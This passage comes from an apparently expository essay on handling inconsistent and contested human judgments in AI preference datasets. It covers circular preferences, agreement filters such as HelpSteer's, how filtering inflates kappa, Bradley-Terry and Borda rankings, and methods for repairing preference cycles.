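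Gustafsson's argument against circles of strict preference does not assume completeness, but the argument for full transitivity, which also covers ties, does. An evaluator therefore has better grounds for questioning a circle of strict preferences than intransitive ties, and little reason to demand a ranking from someone who has none. Filling in the missing preference also has a drawback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an AI system with complete preferences might reliably steer people towards one outcome, such as a particular career, before they have formed a preference themselves.

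### What people would prefer on reflection

Another argument for correction appeals to what people would say if they knew more or thought for longer. It has four steps:

- The target should represent what a person cares about.
- A person's answer to a comparison can misrepresent what they care about.
- With more information or thought, the person would give a different answer that represents it better.
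- An evaluator can find out what that answer would be.

Thoma defends the second step. When people compare two complicated options, they usually start with views about particular features, such as rank and pay, and they can make mistakes in combining those views into a preference. The clearest mistake is to prefer an option that is worse in one respect and better in none. An annotator who picks a reply that is identical to the other except for a wrong phone number has probably made a mistake by their own standards.

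The third step holds when people change their minds because they have learned something, for example that the phone number is wrong. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences can also drift, or change because people decide to live differently or adapt to bad circumstances. In those cases, the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. In the kidney-allocation study, choices alone could not show why people's priorities shifted, so this argument doesn't establish that their later answers are the better target.

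Preferences can also remain circular after reflection. Thoma discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device that causes pain and is paid for each increase in its setting. The self-torturer always prefers the next setting up, since it brings more money for hardly any more pain. But they also prefer the first setting, with no money and no pain, to the last, with a fortune and torturous pain. Someone could understand the whole situation and still hold all these preferences. Chrisoula Andreou, whose book Thoma is discussing, argues that this can be rational.

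For the fourth step, some philosophers define the right target as what an ideal observer, or humanity as a whole, would endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is far from clear how to put this into practice. But an evaluator can do a modest version by showing annotators their three answers, pointing out the circle, and asking whether they want to change any of them and why. If an annotator changes an answer because they missed an error in response B, the evaluator has a corrected answer and a reason for it. An annotator who stands by all three answers has given no grounds for overriding them. Some people will change an answer just to look consistent, so the question should make clear that keeping all three is acceptable.

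### How economists treat inconsistent choosers

Welfare economists face a similar problem. They traditionally judge how well off people are by what those people choose, but choices can depend on timing, presentation and default options.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) still relies on choices, but only on unambiguous ones. It uses the term "ancillary conditions" for features of a choice, such as its timing, that can affect what people choose but shouldn't affect a planner's evaluation. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y, written $x P^* y$, if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Someone who picks the shorter condolence note on Monday and the longer one on Friday has not unambiguously chosen either, so the method leaves the two notes unranked.

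The relation $P^*$ never forms a circle, provided the data cover choices from larger sets as well as from pairs. Suppose someone has circular preferences and picks A when all three options are available:

| Available options | Choice |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |
| A, B and C | A |

The person never chooses B when A is available, so $A P^* B$. They never choose C when B is available, so $B P^* C$. But they choose C over A in the third row and A over C in the fourth, so the method leaves A and C unranked. This removes the circle without requiring a guess about what the person truly prefers. Without the fourth row, all three pairwise choices would count as unambiguous and the circle would remain. An evaluator who collects triples should therefore also ask annotators to pick the best of the three.

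The method's main weakness is that "never" is a demanding standard. If an annotator picks the same response 90 percent of the time and an evaluator asks about the pair under ten different conditions, the chance that all ten answers agree is about $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent. Nearly two thirds of such pairs would therefore be unranked, and asking more questions would raise that share. Bernheim and Rangel accept that widespread inconsistency could make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". They suggest leaving out situations that confuse or manipulate people, but someone then has to decide which situations those are. They also acknowledge that when people choose one thing in advance and another in the moment, we cannot tell from the choices alone which should count.

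In a metric, the method would work like an agreement filter applied to one person's answers. It would increase the excluded share, which is the fraction of intended cases that the metric leaves out. It would also keep consistent mistakes, because an annotator who is always persuaded by a confidently worded wrong answer has chosen it unambiguously.

Other economists try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly, an approach called preference purification. It is meant to give an answer in cases that Bernheim and Rangel leave open. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the approach implicitly treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. If no such agent exists, there may be no fact about which condolence note the person really prefers.

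*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. The defence relies on whether a person's attitudes fit together (structural rationality), not on how the person reasons (procedural rationality). But as with the money pump, consistency alone doesn't identify the purified preference, because reversing any one of three circular preferences would make them fit together.

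### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target altogether. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and those preferences vary with time and context. Preferences are therefore useful evidence of what people value, but an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. They think developers already do something close to this, although they describe it in terms of preferences. When developers ask annotators which response better follows the instructions, the annotators judge the responses against a standard and may not choose the one they would like as users.

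A general-purpose assistant should be judged by the standard of what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When options are incomparable, it helps the user make an informed choice without claiming that one is best. On this view, a user's wavering between emigrating and staying is part of the test case rather than a problem for the target, and the metric scores how well the system helps.

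*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

The most serious problem with the proposal is that people disagree about standards too. If some think a good assistant comforts a grieving user first and others think it should get to the point, their disagreement about the case becomes a disagreement about the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers can use standards people would hypothetically agree to, that groups can run their own systems when doing so barely affects anyone else, and that people can agree on principles more easily than on a ranking of every outcome.

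Separate systems would work well for differences in tone, but they don't help someone who needs one score for a system that everyone uses. Working out what people would agree to involves as much guesswork as working out what they would prefer on reflection. Principles may be easier to agree on partly because they are vague. Both groups could endorse "be considerate" and still score the same response in opposite ways. Narrower standards may help somewhat, as they did when the two Llama 3 judges considered only instruction-following.

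### Disagreement as an end in itself

Xu and colleagues defend keeping disagreement among annotators. Their position paper describes how researchers first treated it as noise to discard and later as a signal that could improve performance. They want to treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), so they would keep it even when recording it doesn't make a model perform better. They argue that annotators who weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently are expressing the diversity of values that alignment is meant to respect.

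However, this argument covers only legitimate disagreement, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to separate from error in practice. If half the annotators miss an invented date, preserving the split in the target treats an oversight like a difference in taste. Sincere judgments can also be poor guides. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that most annotators might be insensitive to some form of discrimination, in which case a system could score well by reproducing that insensitivity.

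Some situations also require a single answer. Xu and colleagues give the example of a court, which has to issue one ruling but can publish dissenting opinions alongside it. Similarly, a metric's published data can include every judgment, even where the score depends on one answer. The claim that disagreement is worth recording is therefore weaker, and easier to defend, than the claim that a system should get credit for matching every side.

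### Consistent people who disagree

The arguments for correction apply to individuals: the money pump concerns someone who loses out because of their own preferences, and the argument from reflection concerns what that person would later think. Neither gives a reason to correct people who are each consistent but disagree with each other. If one annotator wants sympathy first and another wants practical steps, no one can exploit either of them, and a month's reflection may leave both more certain.

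Treating the majority as correct can even create incoherence. In the Condorcet cycle, each of the three people loses the vote on one pair. Keeping only the majority labels therefore marks each person wrong once and turns three consistent rankings into a circular target.

A group that acts as one agent can still lose money to a money pump. Suppose the three people are a committee that holds contract A and votes on the dean's offers. The majority preferences match the candidate's, so if the majority would still prefer A to B after a $20 charge, the committee would also pay to keep contract A. That is a good reason for the committee to change its voting rule, but not for any member to change their mind. An AI system that serves all three people may also need one consistent policy, and its designer may have to choose a ranking. The designer would then be deciding how to treat people who disagree,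 and should not present the result as what they all prefer.

The usual technical argument for combining everyone's preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including completeness and transitivity, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and giving someone's preferences a low weight doesn't show that those preferences are mistaken.

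Individual errors still need correcting. If some annotators overlooked an invented date, the evaluator can point it out and ask them again. Dropping a whole case is defensible when the record is faulty and no one can repair it. Otherwise, dropping it discards accurate information about what people think.

| Kind of incoherence | What would justify correcting it | Defensible treatments |
|---|---|---|
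| Intransitive preferences | The person made a slip, changed criterion between pairs, or revises an answer after seeing the circle | Use the revised answers; preserve or flag the circle if the person stands by it |
| Contradictory judgments | The person was careless, or learned something relevant between the two answers | Use the careful or better-informed answer; average, preserve or flag if the person is wavering |
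| Contested case | Some annotators overlooked a fact or misread the instructions | Correct those answers, then preserve or flag what remains; average only if the system needs one policy for everyone |
| Condorcet cycle | Only errors in the individual rankings, since the circle comes from combining them | Preserve or flag; choose a single ranking only as an openly stated decision |

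## Dropping the cases on which people disagree

Developers often remove contested cases from a preference dataset before training or testing with it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter in enough detail to follow by hand. Nvidia had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, which HelpSteer3-Preference later reused.

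### The HelpSteer filter, step by step

The filter works much like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference:

1. Keep the three most similar annotations.
2. Drop the pair if they spread over more than two points. This removed 10 percent of the pairs.
3. Drop the pair if their average rounds to zero. This removed another 22 percent.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3, with two annotators favouring each response. The three closest ratings, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so step 2 removes the pair. A filter that allowed a four-point span would have averaged those three ratings to 1.33 and labelled the second response "slightly better", a rating that none of the annotators gave.

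Step 3 removes mild two-to-one splits, such as −1, −1 and 1. The stated reason for both steps is that these cases leave the annotators' true preference too uncertain and would add noise to training.

The filter left 7,118 pairs, which is 78 percent of the 9,125 that the HelpSteer3-Preference paper by Wang and colleagues lists for the earlier dataset. The 22 percent therefore seems to be a share of the pairs that survived step 2. If so, the two steps together removed about 30 percent of the pairs (1 − 0.9 × 0.78).

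Together, steps 2 and 3 keep a pair with at least three ratings exactly when the three closest ratings all favor the same response. Three ratings that favor the same response always lie within two points of each other. Because the scale has no zero, three ratings that favor different responses can lie that close only if they are all −1s and 1s, and their average then rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped.

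The effect of this condition depends on how many people judged the pair. With three annotators, one dissenter is enough to remove the pair. With five, at least three always favor the same response, so the filter keeps the pair (unless there is a tie for the closest three judgments) and discards up to two dissenting judgments.

### Agreement that the filter produces by itself

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which can be written as

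$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two annotators' ratings of the same pair, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference to expect if the ratings had nothing to do with the pair. As before, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Squaring the differences makes a clash between −3 and 3 count far more than one between −1 and 1.

Kappa was 0.489 for the raw annotations, 0.843 after step 2 and 0.878 after step 3. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability. But the filter selects annotations for their similarity, which is also what kappa measures, so it would have produced much of the rise whatever the annotators did.

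Suppose five annotators answer each yes-or-no question by tossing coins. At least three of the five answers always match, so if the filter keeps only the three most similar answers, kappa rises from 0 to 1 although nobody read the responses. To reach 1 with fewer annotators, the filter also has to drop the questions on which no three answers match.

| Annotators per question | Questions that survive | Kappa before | Kappa after |
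|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 62.5% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Random ratings on the HelpSteer scale would do almost as well. Suppose three annotators rate every pair at random. A quarter of the pairs survive, namely those where all three ratings happen to favor the same response. Two random ratings from 1, 2 and 3 have an average squared difference of 4/3, while two from the whole scale have an average squared difference of 28/3. Kappa for the surviving pairs is therefore 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. (Counting −1 and 1 as one step apart instead of two gives 0.77.)

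The raw kappa of 0.489, measured before filtering, shows that Nvidia's annotators were clearly not answering at random. To test how reliable the filtered labels are, an evaluator could hold back one annotator's rating from each pair, filter the other ratings, and check how often the held-back rating agrees with the resulting label. If every annotator tossed a coin, they would agree half the time, however strict the filter.

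### Dropping a case or dropping an annotator

The filter dates back to *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), where annotators scored each response separately on a five-point scale. If the first three annotators' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the response, and the researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most closely.

Adding two annotators settles such a dispute almost automatically. Five scores on a five-point scale span at most four points, so either the lowest three or the highest three must lie within two points of each other. If the researchers keep the three closest helpfulness scores, the response will pass a two-point limit whatever scores the two new annotators give.

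The vendor also removed annotations from people who consistently disagreed with others. The last step, which applied the two-point limit, removed about 10 percent of the samples, but Nvidia and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations over the whole process. The excluded share counts only missing cases, so on its own it would give little idea of how many human judgments were removed.

Readers can count the cases that were dropped, but dropping the dissenting annotators instead hides the disagreement, because a three-to-two split then looks like three to zero. Removing those annotators from the whole dataset can also exclude the preferences of a consistent minority, such as people who prefer short responses.

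Removing annotators may not reduce disagreement much. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an AI system's response met a given medical criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the 29,511 cases. Seven physicians graded unusually, but removing their judgments lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

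Some of the disagreement came from how the cases were written. When a prompt lacked context or used ambiguous phrasing, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for prompts with no uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. Adding the missing details to a prompt may therefore help more than dropping the case or the physician, although this factor explained only about 3 percent of the variation. The analysis was possible because HealthBench's data include individual votes, even where physicians disagreed.

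### Dropping test cases

The HelpSteer filters mainly remove training pairs. A reward model trained without contested pairs still has to score responses to similar prompts later, and only a test that includes such prompts can measure how well it does. HelpSteer2-Preference includes 352 validation pairs that went through the same filter as the training pairs, so a model's accuracy on them covers only cases on which at least the annotators closest to one another agreed.

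*Omni-Reward*, by Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), includes a test of reward models for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each case pairs two responses with a stated criterion for judging them, so annotators have less room to disagree about what matters. Three annotators labelled each case and could declare a tie. The researchers discarded 23 percent of the cases because the criterion was invalid, and then 15 percent because the annotators' preferences conflicted, which left 3,725 cases.

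Conflicting judgments are more likely to reflect a mistake when people apply a stated criterion than when they judge which response is better overall. But careful people can still disagree about which response is "more creative", while they mostly shouldn't disagree about which "contains fewer factual errors". Publishing the discarded cases with their criteria would let others see which kind of criterion the 15 percent involved.

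Wang and colleagues drop pairs with large disagreements from HelpSteer3-Preference. They explain that either the task was too subjective or the annotators missed something important, but their filter treats both cases the same way.

Test designers can also remove cases people are likely to dispute before anyone sees them. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares long research reports written by AI systems, using existing scores to decide which report is better. For one of its two sources, it keeps a comparison only if at least three of four subscores (comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability) favor the same report as the average does. This removes comparisons in which one report is deeper and more comprehensive but the other is more readable and follows the instructions better, the trade-offs most likely to divide readers.

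The same researchers also removed comparisons in which the scores were far apart, to stop the test from being too easy. A benchmark can therefore exclude trade-offs and still be difficult.

### Discussion before dropping

Annotators can also discuss their disagreements before anyone drops a case. In DeepResearch RewardBench, three annotators with doctoral training ranked the reports independently and then discussed their differences. Agreement rose from 63 percent to about 85 percent. The researchers discarded the cases still in dispute, reasoning that each report might have its own advantages and there might be no clear winner.

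Discussion finds errors better than an agreement filter does, because one annotator can point out an invented citation that another missed. But people also give way to confident colleagues or get tired of arguing, so a rise in agreement after discussion doesn't show how much came from better information. Recording each annotator's ranking before and after the discussion, with the reason for any change, would help to separate better information from deference and fatigue.

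Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, go further and skip the independent stage. To build a test of reward models for image editing, they had pairs of experts discuss each set of images in real time until they agreed on a ranking. These rankings matched the majority view of the full expert group more than 97 percent of the time, which suggests that they don't depend much on which two experts took part. The public might still disagree with them, since all the annotators were specialists in generative AI. The experts could also place images in the same tier, and the researchers left out comparisons within a tier.

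Some medical test designers revise disputed cases. For *LiveClin* (2026), a test based on clinical cases, one physician labelled each question and another inspected it, and questions with any discrepancy went back for revision. The physicians disputed 8.7 percent of the 1,407 cases, and 12 remained unsettled after the second round. Revision works well when the dispute is about a faulty question or a medical fact. It's less suitable for a choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one, where patients would differ.

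### What moral benchmarks leave out

Moral benchmarks have used agreement filters for years. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that tests whether models can predict common moral judgments. To keep the examples clear-cut, the researchers had several workers relabel each one and discarded those with low agreement. For longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, they required at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent agreement.

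The researchers also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual stories. A figure for annotator disagreement doesn't reflect these choices. If nobody writes a question about capital punishment, annotators can't disagree about it and the filter can't remove it. An evaluator can calculate the excluded share only after specifying which cases the metric was meant to cover.

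Agreement also depends on who is asked. The annotators came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Indian annotators matched the recorded answers on 93.9 percent of the test questions about everyday morality, so people in other countries may judge even some of the clear-cut cases differently.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept a separate set of about 1,000 stories on which Reddit users were split, to test whether models can recognise disagreement. This leaves the main score simple and lets others study some of the contested cases.

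Recent moral datasets vary in what annotators must agree on. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) starts from a set of invented dilemmas called MoralChoice and keeps those where three annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions breaks a particular moral rule. The annotators disagreed about at least one action in 42 scenarios. This filter is fairly mild, because people can agree that a lie breaks the rule against deception and still disagree about whether to tell it.

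*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a filter on whether a question is a moral one rather than one of etiquette, prudence or taste. The filter removed 15 of 242 pairs (6 percent) overall, but 9 of the 89 moral pairs (10 percent) and none of the 40 purely descriptive ones. Reporting only the overall share would understate the loss of moral pairs, the category that matters most for a moral benchmark, so it's better to report the share for each category.

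Other researchers look for contested cases on purpose. *MoReBench* (2025) collects morally ambiguous situations and evaluates how a model reasons about them. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) keeps a dilemma only if three AI judges give sufficiently different answers, though AI judges may disagree where people don't. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) takes scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, treats disagreement about them as meaningful, and reports the distribution of answers as well as the majority label.

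### The case for dropping

Dropping some cases is reasonable because datasets contain misclicks, misread instructions and overlooked errors, and asking every annotator again may be too expensive.

Close cases also produce unreliable labels. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer response A to response B. If three randomly chosen annotators judge the pair, the majority will favor B about 35 percent of the time. A system that always picked the response most people prefer would score only about 65 percent on such pairs. If 90 percent of people prefer A, the majority of three favors B only about 3 percent of the time. Leaving out the close pairs therefore makes an accuracy score less noisy.

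Collecting more judgments would help, but it's expensive. To be reasonably confident that a 60–40 pair leans towards A, an evaluator needs roughly 100 annotators, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 annotators per sample and still needed about 1,000 people. Dropping close pairs can be sensible for a test that scores plain accuracy on a limited budget. But one label describes a close pair badly, and a distributional target would fix much of that problem while keeping the pair.

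There is also evidence that filtering improves reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million for training. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve the initial reward model, but adding filtered pairs consistently improved it.

Unlike Nvidia's filter, this one uses no new human annotators in its large-scale stage, where it checks each pair's existing label against reward models and AI judges. The researchers had put all the human-labelled pairs into an earlier stage, so most of the pairs the large-scale filter removed were probably ones that machines had labelled badly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for dropping pairs on which people disagree.

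A smaller experiment from the same project suggests that careful checking matters more than filtering alone. The initial reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Adding pairs checked by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. When the checkers also had guidelines for each pair and could use search engines and AI tools, the average was 74.2.

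Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added those pairs back to the training data, which raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels may have been wrong, and correcting them would explain the gain. Reversing a minority preference could also raise the score, because it produces the majority preference and the benchmark records only one preferred response per pair. We therefore can't tell from the gain how many of the discarded labels were errors and how many were unpopular opinions.

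Benchmarks of this kind are poor at detecting the downsides of filtering, since they don't reward a model for knowing that people disagree. Results also depend on the task. In the toxicity experiment described earlier, requiring full consensus gave the smallest improvement of the five methods. Liu and colleagues say that not all discarded pairs are incorrect or useless, and that their annotation rules may not fully capture minority preferences.

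## Averaging the judgments into one label or ranking

Instead of dropping contested cases, developers can average the judgments. They mostly do this by taking a majority vote or the mean rating, or by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the comparisons. Each method discards different information, and the three can rank the same responses differently.

### What each method discards

Suppose five annotators rate pairs of responses on the HelpSteer3-Preference scale, where negative ratings favor the first response and positive ratings favor the second.

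| Ratings | Majority vote | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −3, −3 | Second response | −0.6, in favor of the first |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Second response | 1 |
| 3, 3, 3, −2, −2 | Second response | 1 |

In the first row, three people slightly prefer the second response and two strongly prefer the first. The majority vote ignores how strongly people feel, so it favors the second response, while the mean favors the first. The other two rows have the same majority label and the same mean, although the annotators agree in one and disagree in the other. A metric that stores only the label or the mean treats these two rows as the same.

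The mean also relies on everyone using the scale in the same way. One annotator's −3 may express no more than another's −1.

A Bradley-Terry fit usually starts from wins and losses and combines them across pairs, so a response's score depends on how it did against every response it was compared with. The fit can therefore rank two responses that nobody compared directly. It discards who made each judgment and the circular part of the comparisons.

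### Fitting scores to a circle

In the Condorcet cycle with three equally common rankings, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the dataset has equally many comparisons of each pair, each response wins half of its comparisons overall, two thirds against one rival and one third against the other. The fitted model therefore gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Its average training penalty is 0.693 per comparison, the same as for guessing, whereas a model that predicted the two-thirds majorities would have a penalty of 0.637. The fitted scores would also be equal if everyone found the three responses equally good.

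The outcome changes if some pairs are missing. Pásztor and colleagues point out that a dataset with only the comparisons of A with B and B with C puts A first. Each two-thirds majority corresponds to a score difference of about 0.69, so A scores 1.39 above C, and the model predicts that 80 percent of people prefer A to C, although only a third do. Leaving out the comparisons of A with B instead puts B first, and leaving out those of B with C puts C first.

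Uneven sampling alone can cause this. If the dataset has a tenth as many comparisons of A with C as of each of the other pairs, A still comes first, and the model predicts that 74 percent prefer it to C. Anyone using a fitted ranking as a target should therefore check how often annotators compared each pair.

Real reward models compute scores from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. If the embedding doesn't distinguish A from C, the two get the same score, which hides part of the cycle but also leaves the model unable to rank them. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts: distinctions that the embedding misses, and comparisons that no single set of scores can reproduce. They tested this on synthetic data and on human judgments of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers.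 Finer embeddings reduced the first part and increased the second, so the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The second part includes every departure from the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't measure how common majority cycles are.

### When scores can match every majority

Giving the higher score to whichever response the majority prefers is a weaker requirement than matching exact probabilities with a single score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no pair is exactly tied, a reward model can meet this weaker requirement if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

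No score $r$ can fit a cycle, since it would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. If there is no cycle, we can construct $r$. We start with any response and keep moving to one that beats the current one. We can never return to an earlier response, so we end at one that nothing beats. We give that response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

Checking groups of three is enough, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

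### How likely cycles become as responses multiply

Cycles are fairly rare with three responses. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings, and about 6 percent of the draws produced a cycle.

The chance that the majority's preferences form a cycle grows with the number of responses. Suppose three labelers each pick a ranking at random. For any three responses, the chance of a cycle is 1/18, since 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings produce one. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, each ordered independently of the others. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least $1 - (17/18)^{10}$, or about 44 percent. With 300 responses, it is over 99 percent.

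Liu and colleagues prove a general version. With $n$ responses and three or more labelers,

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The proof assumes that every labeler has a strict ranking of all the responses, that labelers choose their rankings independently, and that all rankings are equally likely.

A second version of the theorem replaces the last assumption with the Luce model. Each response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$, and a labeler builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must lie between two fixed positive bounds, and the constants then depend on those bounds and on the number of labelers.

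The theorem concerns a growing number of responses, not a growing pool of annotators as Dong and colleagues describe it. Under the Luce model, more annotators usually make cycles less likely. The share of the population that prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores $\log \lambda_i$ and $\log \lambda_j$. A reward model can therefore represent the population's preferences perfectly, and the cycles come from asking only a few people. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three produces a cycle 2.5 percent of the time, and a panel of a hundred almost never does. The theorem is a good reason to distrust the majorities of small panels, which most preference datasets use, but it doesn't show that the public's preferences are circular.

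Real responses don't fully meet the assumptions:

- **Equally likely rankings.** Annotators would then agree only by chance, and kappa would be about 0. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.
- **Strict rankings.** Annotators sometimes find responses equally good or can't compare them, and some may have circular preferences of their own.
- **Independent rankings with no further structure.** Disagreement often follows a pattern, such as a taste for longer or shorter responses. If everyone has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal, majority preferences never form a cycle, however many responses there are. Cycles become possible again if people also care about something else, such as format.
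- **Bounded weights.** This is plausible for a set of competent responses, but not for one that includes gibberish.

A language model can produce thousands of responses to one prompt, but many will be the same answer in slightly different words, as Halpern and colleagues note, so a preference cycle among three such paraphrases hardly matters.

A cycle is also not a problem for a metric that identifies only the best response, as long as one response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them. Under the same assumptions, though, such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses, $n$, grows. With three labelers, the probability of having one falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it.

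### Bradley-Terry training and the Borda count

Even when there is no cycle and suitable scores exist, Bradley-Terry training may not find them. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to another response drawn at random. Halpern and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda counts if it has unlimited data and can give each response any score. This is because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate.

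The Borda ranking can contradict the majority. For the user whose dog has died, reply A gives the practical steps, B combines the steps with sympathy, and C offers only sympathy. Suppose 60 percent of people rank the replies ABC and 40 percent BCA.

| Reply | Against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A (steps) | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.60 |
| B (both) | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.70 |
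| C (sympathy) | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.20 |

A majority of people prefer A to each of the other two replies, and the majority preferences contain no cycle. But when each pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks B first and predicts that about 58 percent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do.

B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. An evaluator who wants that compromise should say so, because describing the result as "what most people prefer" would be wrong here.

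The same people's judgments of the same three replies produce a different winner if each pair is reduced to its majority label before fitting, as many developers do. The fit then ranks replies by the number of majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule, and A comes first with two wins.

Adding a near-duplicate reply can also change the winner. If we add a paraphrase of A that everyone ranks just below A, A's Borda count rises to 0.73, because A now also beats the paraphrase, and B's falls to 0.60. A moves into first place although nobody has changed their mind about the original three replies.

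Halpern and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the Borda result for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Siththaranjan and colleagues study hidden context, which is anything that affects a preference but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Dong and colleagues summarise the result as saying that averaging over hidden context can give very different results from maximising average benefit. For example, if 60 percent of people find one response slightly better than another and 40 percent find it much worse, that response still gets the higher score, because wins and losses don't measure how much better or worse each person finds it.

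### Repairing a circle

An evaluator can look for the consistent ranking that changes the fewest majority results instead of fitting scores. In a post on the forum LessWrong, niplav studies this kind of repair by drawing an arrow from each preferred option to the one it beats, then finding the ranking that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows. Reversing an arrow counts as two changes.

One of niplav's examples has four options and two equally near rankings. A case with the same structure, with vote shares added, shows how much depends on the definition of "nearest". Suppose annotators compared five of the six pairs among responses A, B, C and D:

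- 55 percent prefer A to B, and 55 percent prefer A to C.
- 55 percent prefer B to D, and 55 percent prefer C to D.
- 90 percent prefer D to A.
- Nobody compared B with C.

The judgments contain two cycles, A–B–D and A–C–D, and both include the preference for D over A. Reversing that preference removes both cycles. The evaluator still has to add a result for B and C, and either order is equally close to the original judgments, so ABCD and ACBD tie as the nearest rankings.

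Both rankings also overturn D over A, the only result on which people largely agree. A repair that takes margins into account avoids this, because reversing D over A would override a margin of 80 percentage points, while reversing one weak result in each cycle overrides only 20 points in total. There are four ways to do the latter, and they lead to six rankings that are equally close to the judgments. A third option is HodgeRank, which ranks responses by the scores from the Hodge decomposition.

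| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewest results changed | ABCD or ACBD |
| Smallest total margin overridden | BCDA, CBDA, BDAC, CDAB, DABC or DACB |
| HodgeRank, using the margins | D first, B and C level, A last |

The first repair puts A first and D last, and HodgeRank does the reverse. The six rankings in the middle row agree only that D is better than A, which contradicts the first repair.

Finding the ranking with the fewest changes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but with five responses an evaluator can check all 120 rankings. HodgeRank is fast for large sets and gives one set of scores, possibly with ties. As niplav proves, if the options can be divided into two groups so that every option in the first beats every option in the second, the fewest-changes repair ranks the whole first group above the second. So if three responses form a cycle but each of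 them beats all the remaining responses, the repair keeps all three above the rest.

An evaluator who has to repair a cycle could find all the rankings tied for closest to the original judgments and score a system only on the pairs where those rankings agree. This avoids choosing one of them arbitrarily, but it leaves some pairs out of the score and still depends on how distance is measured.

### How reward models treat divergent pairs

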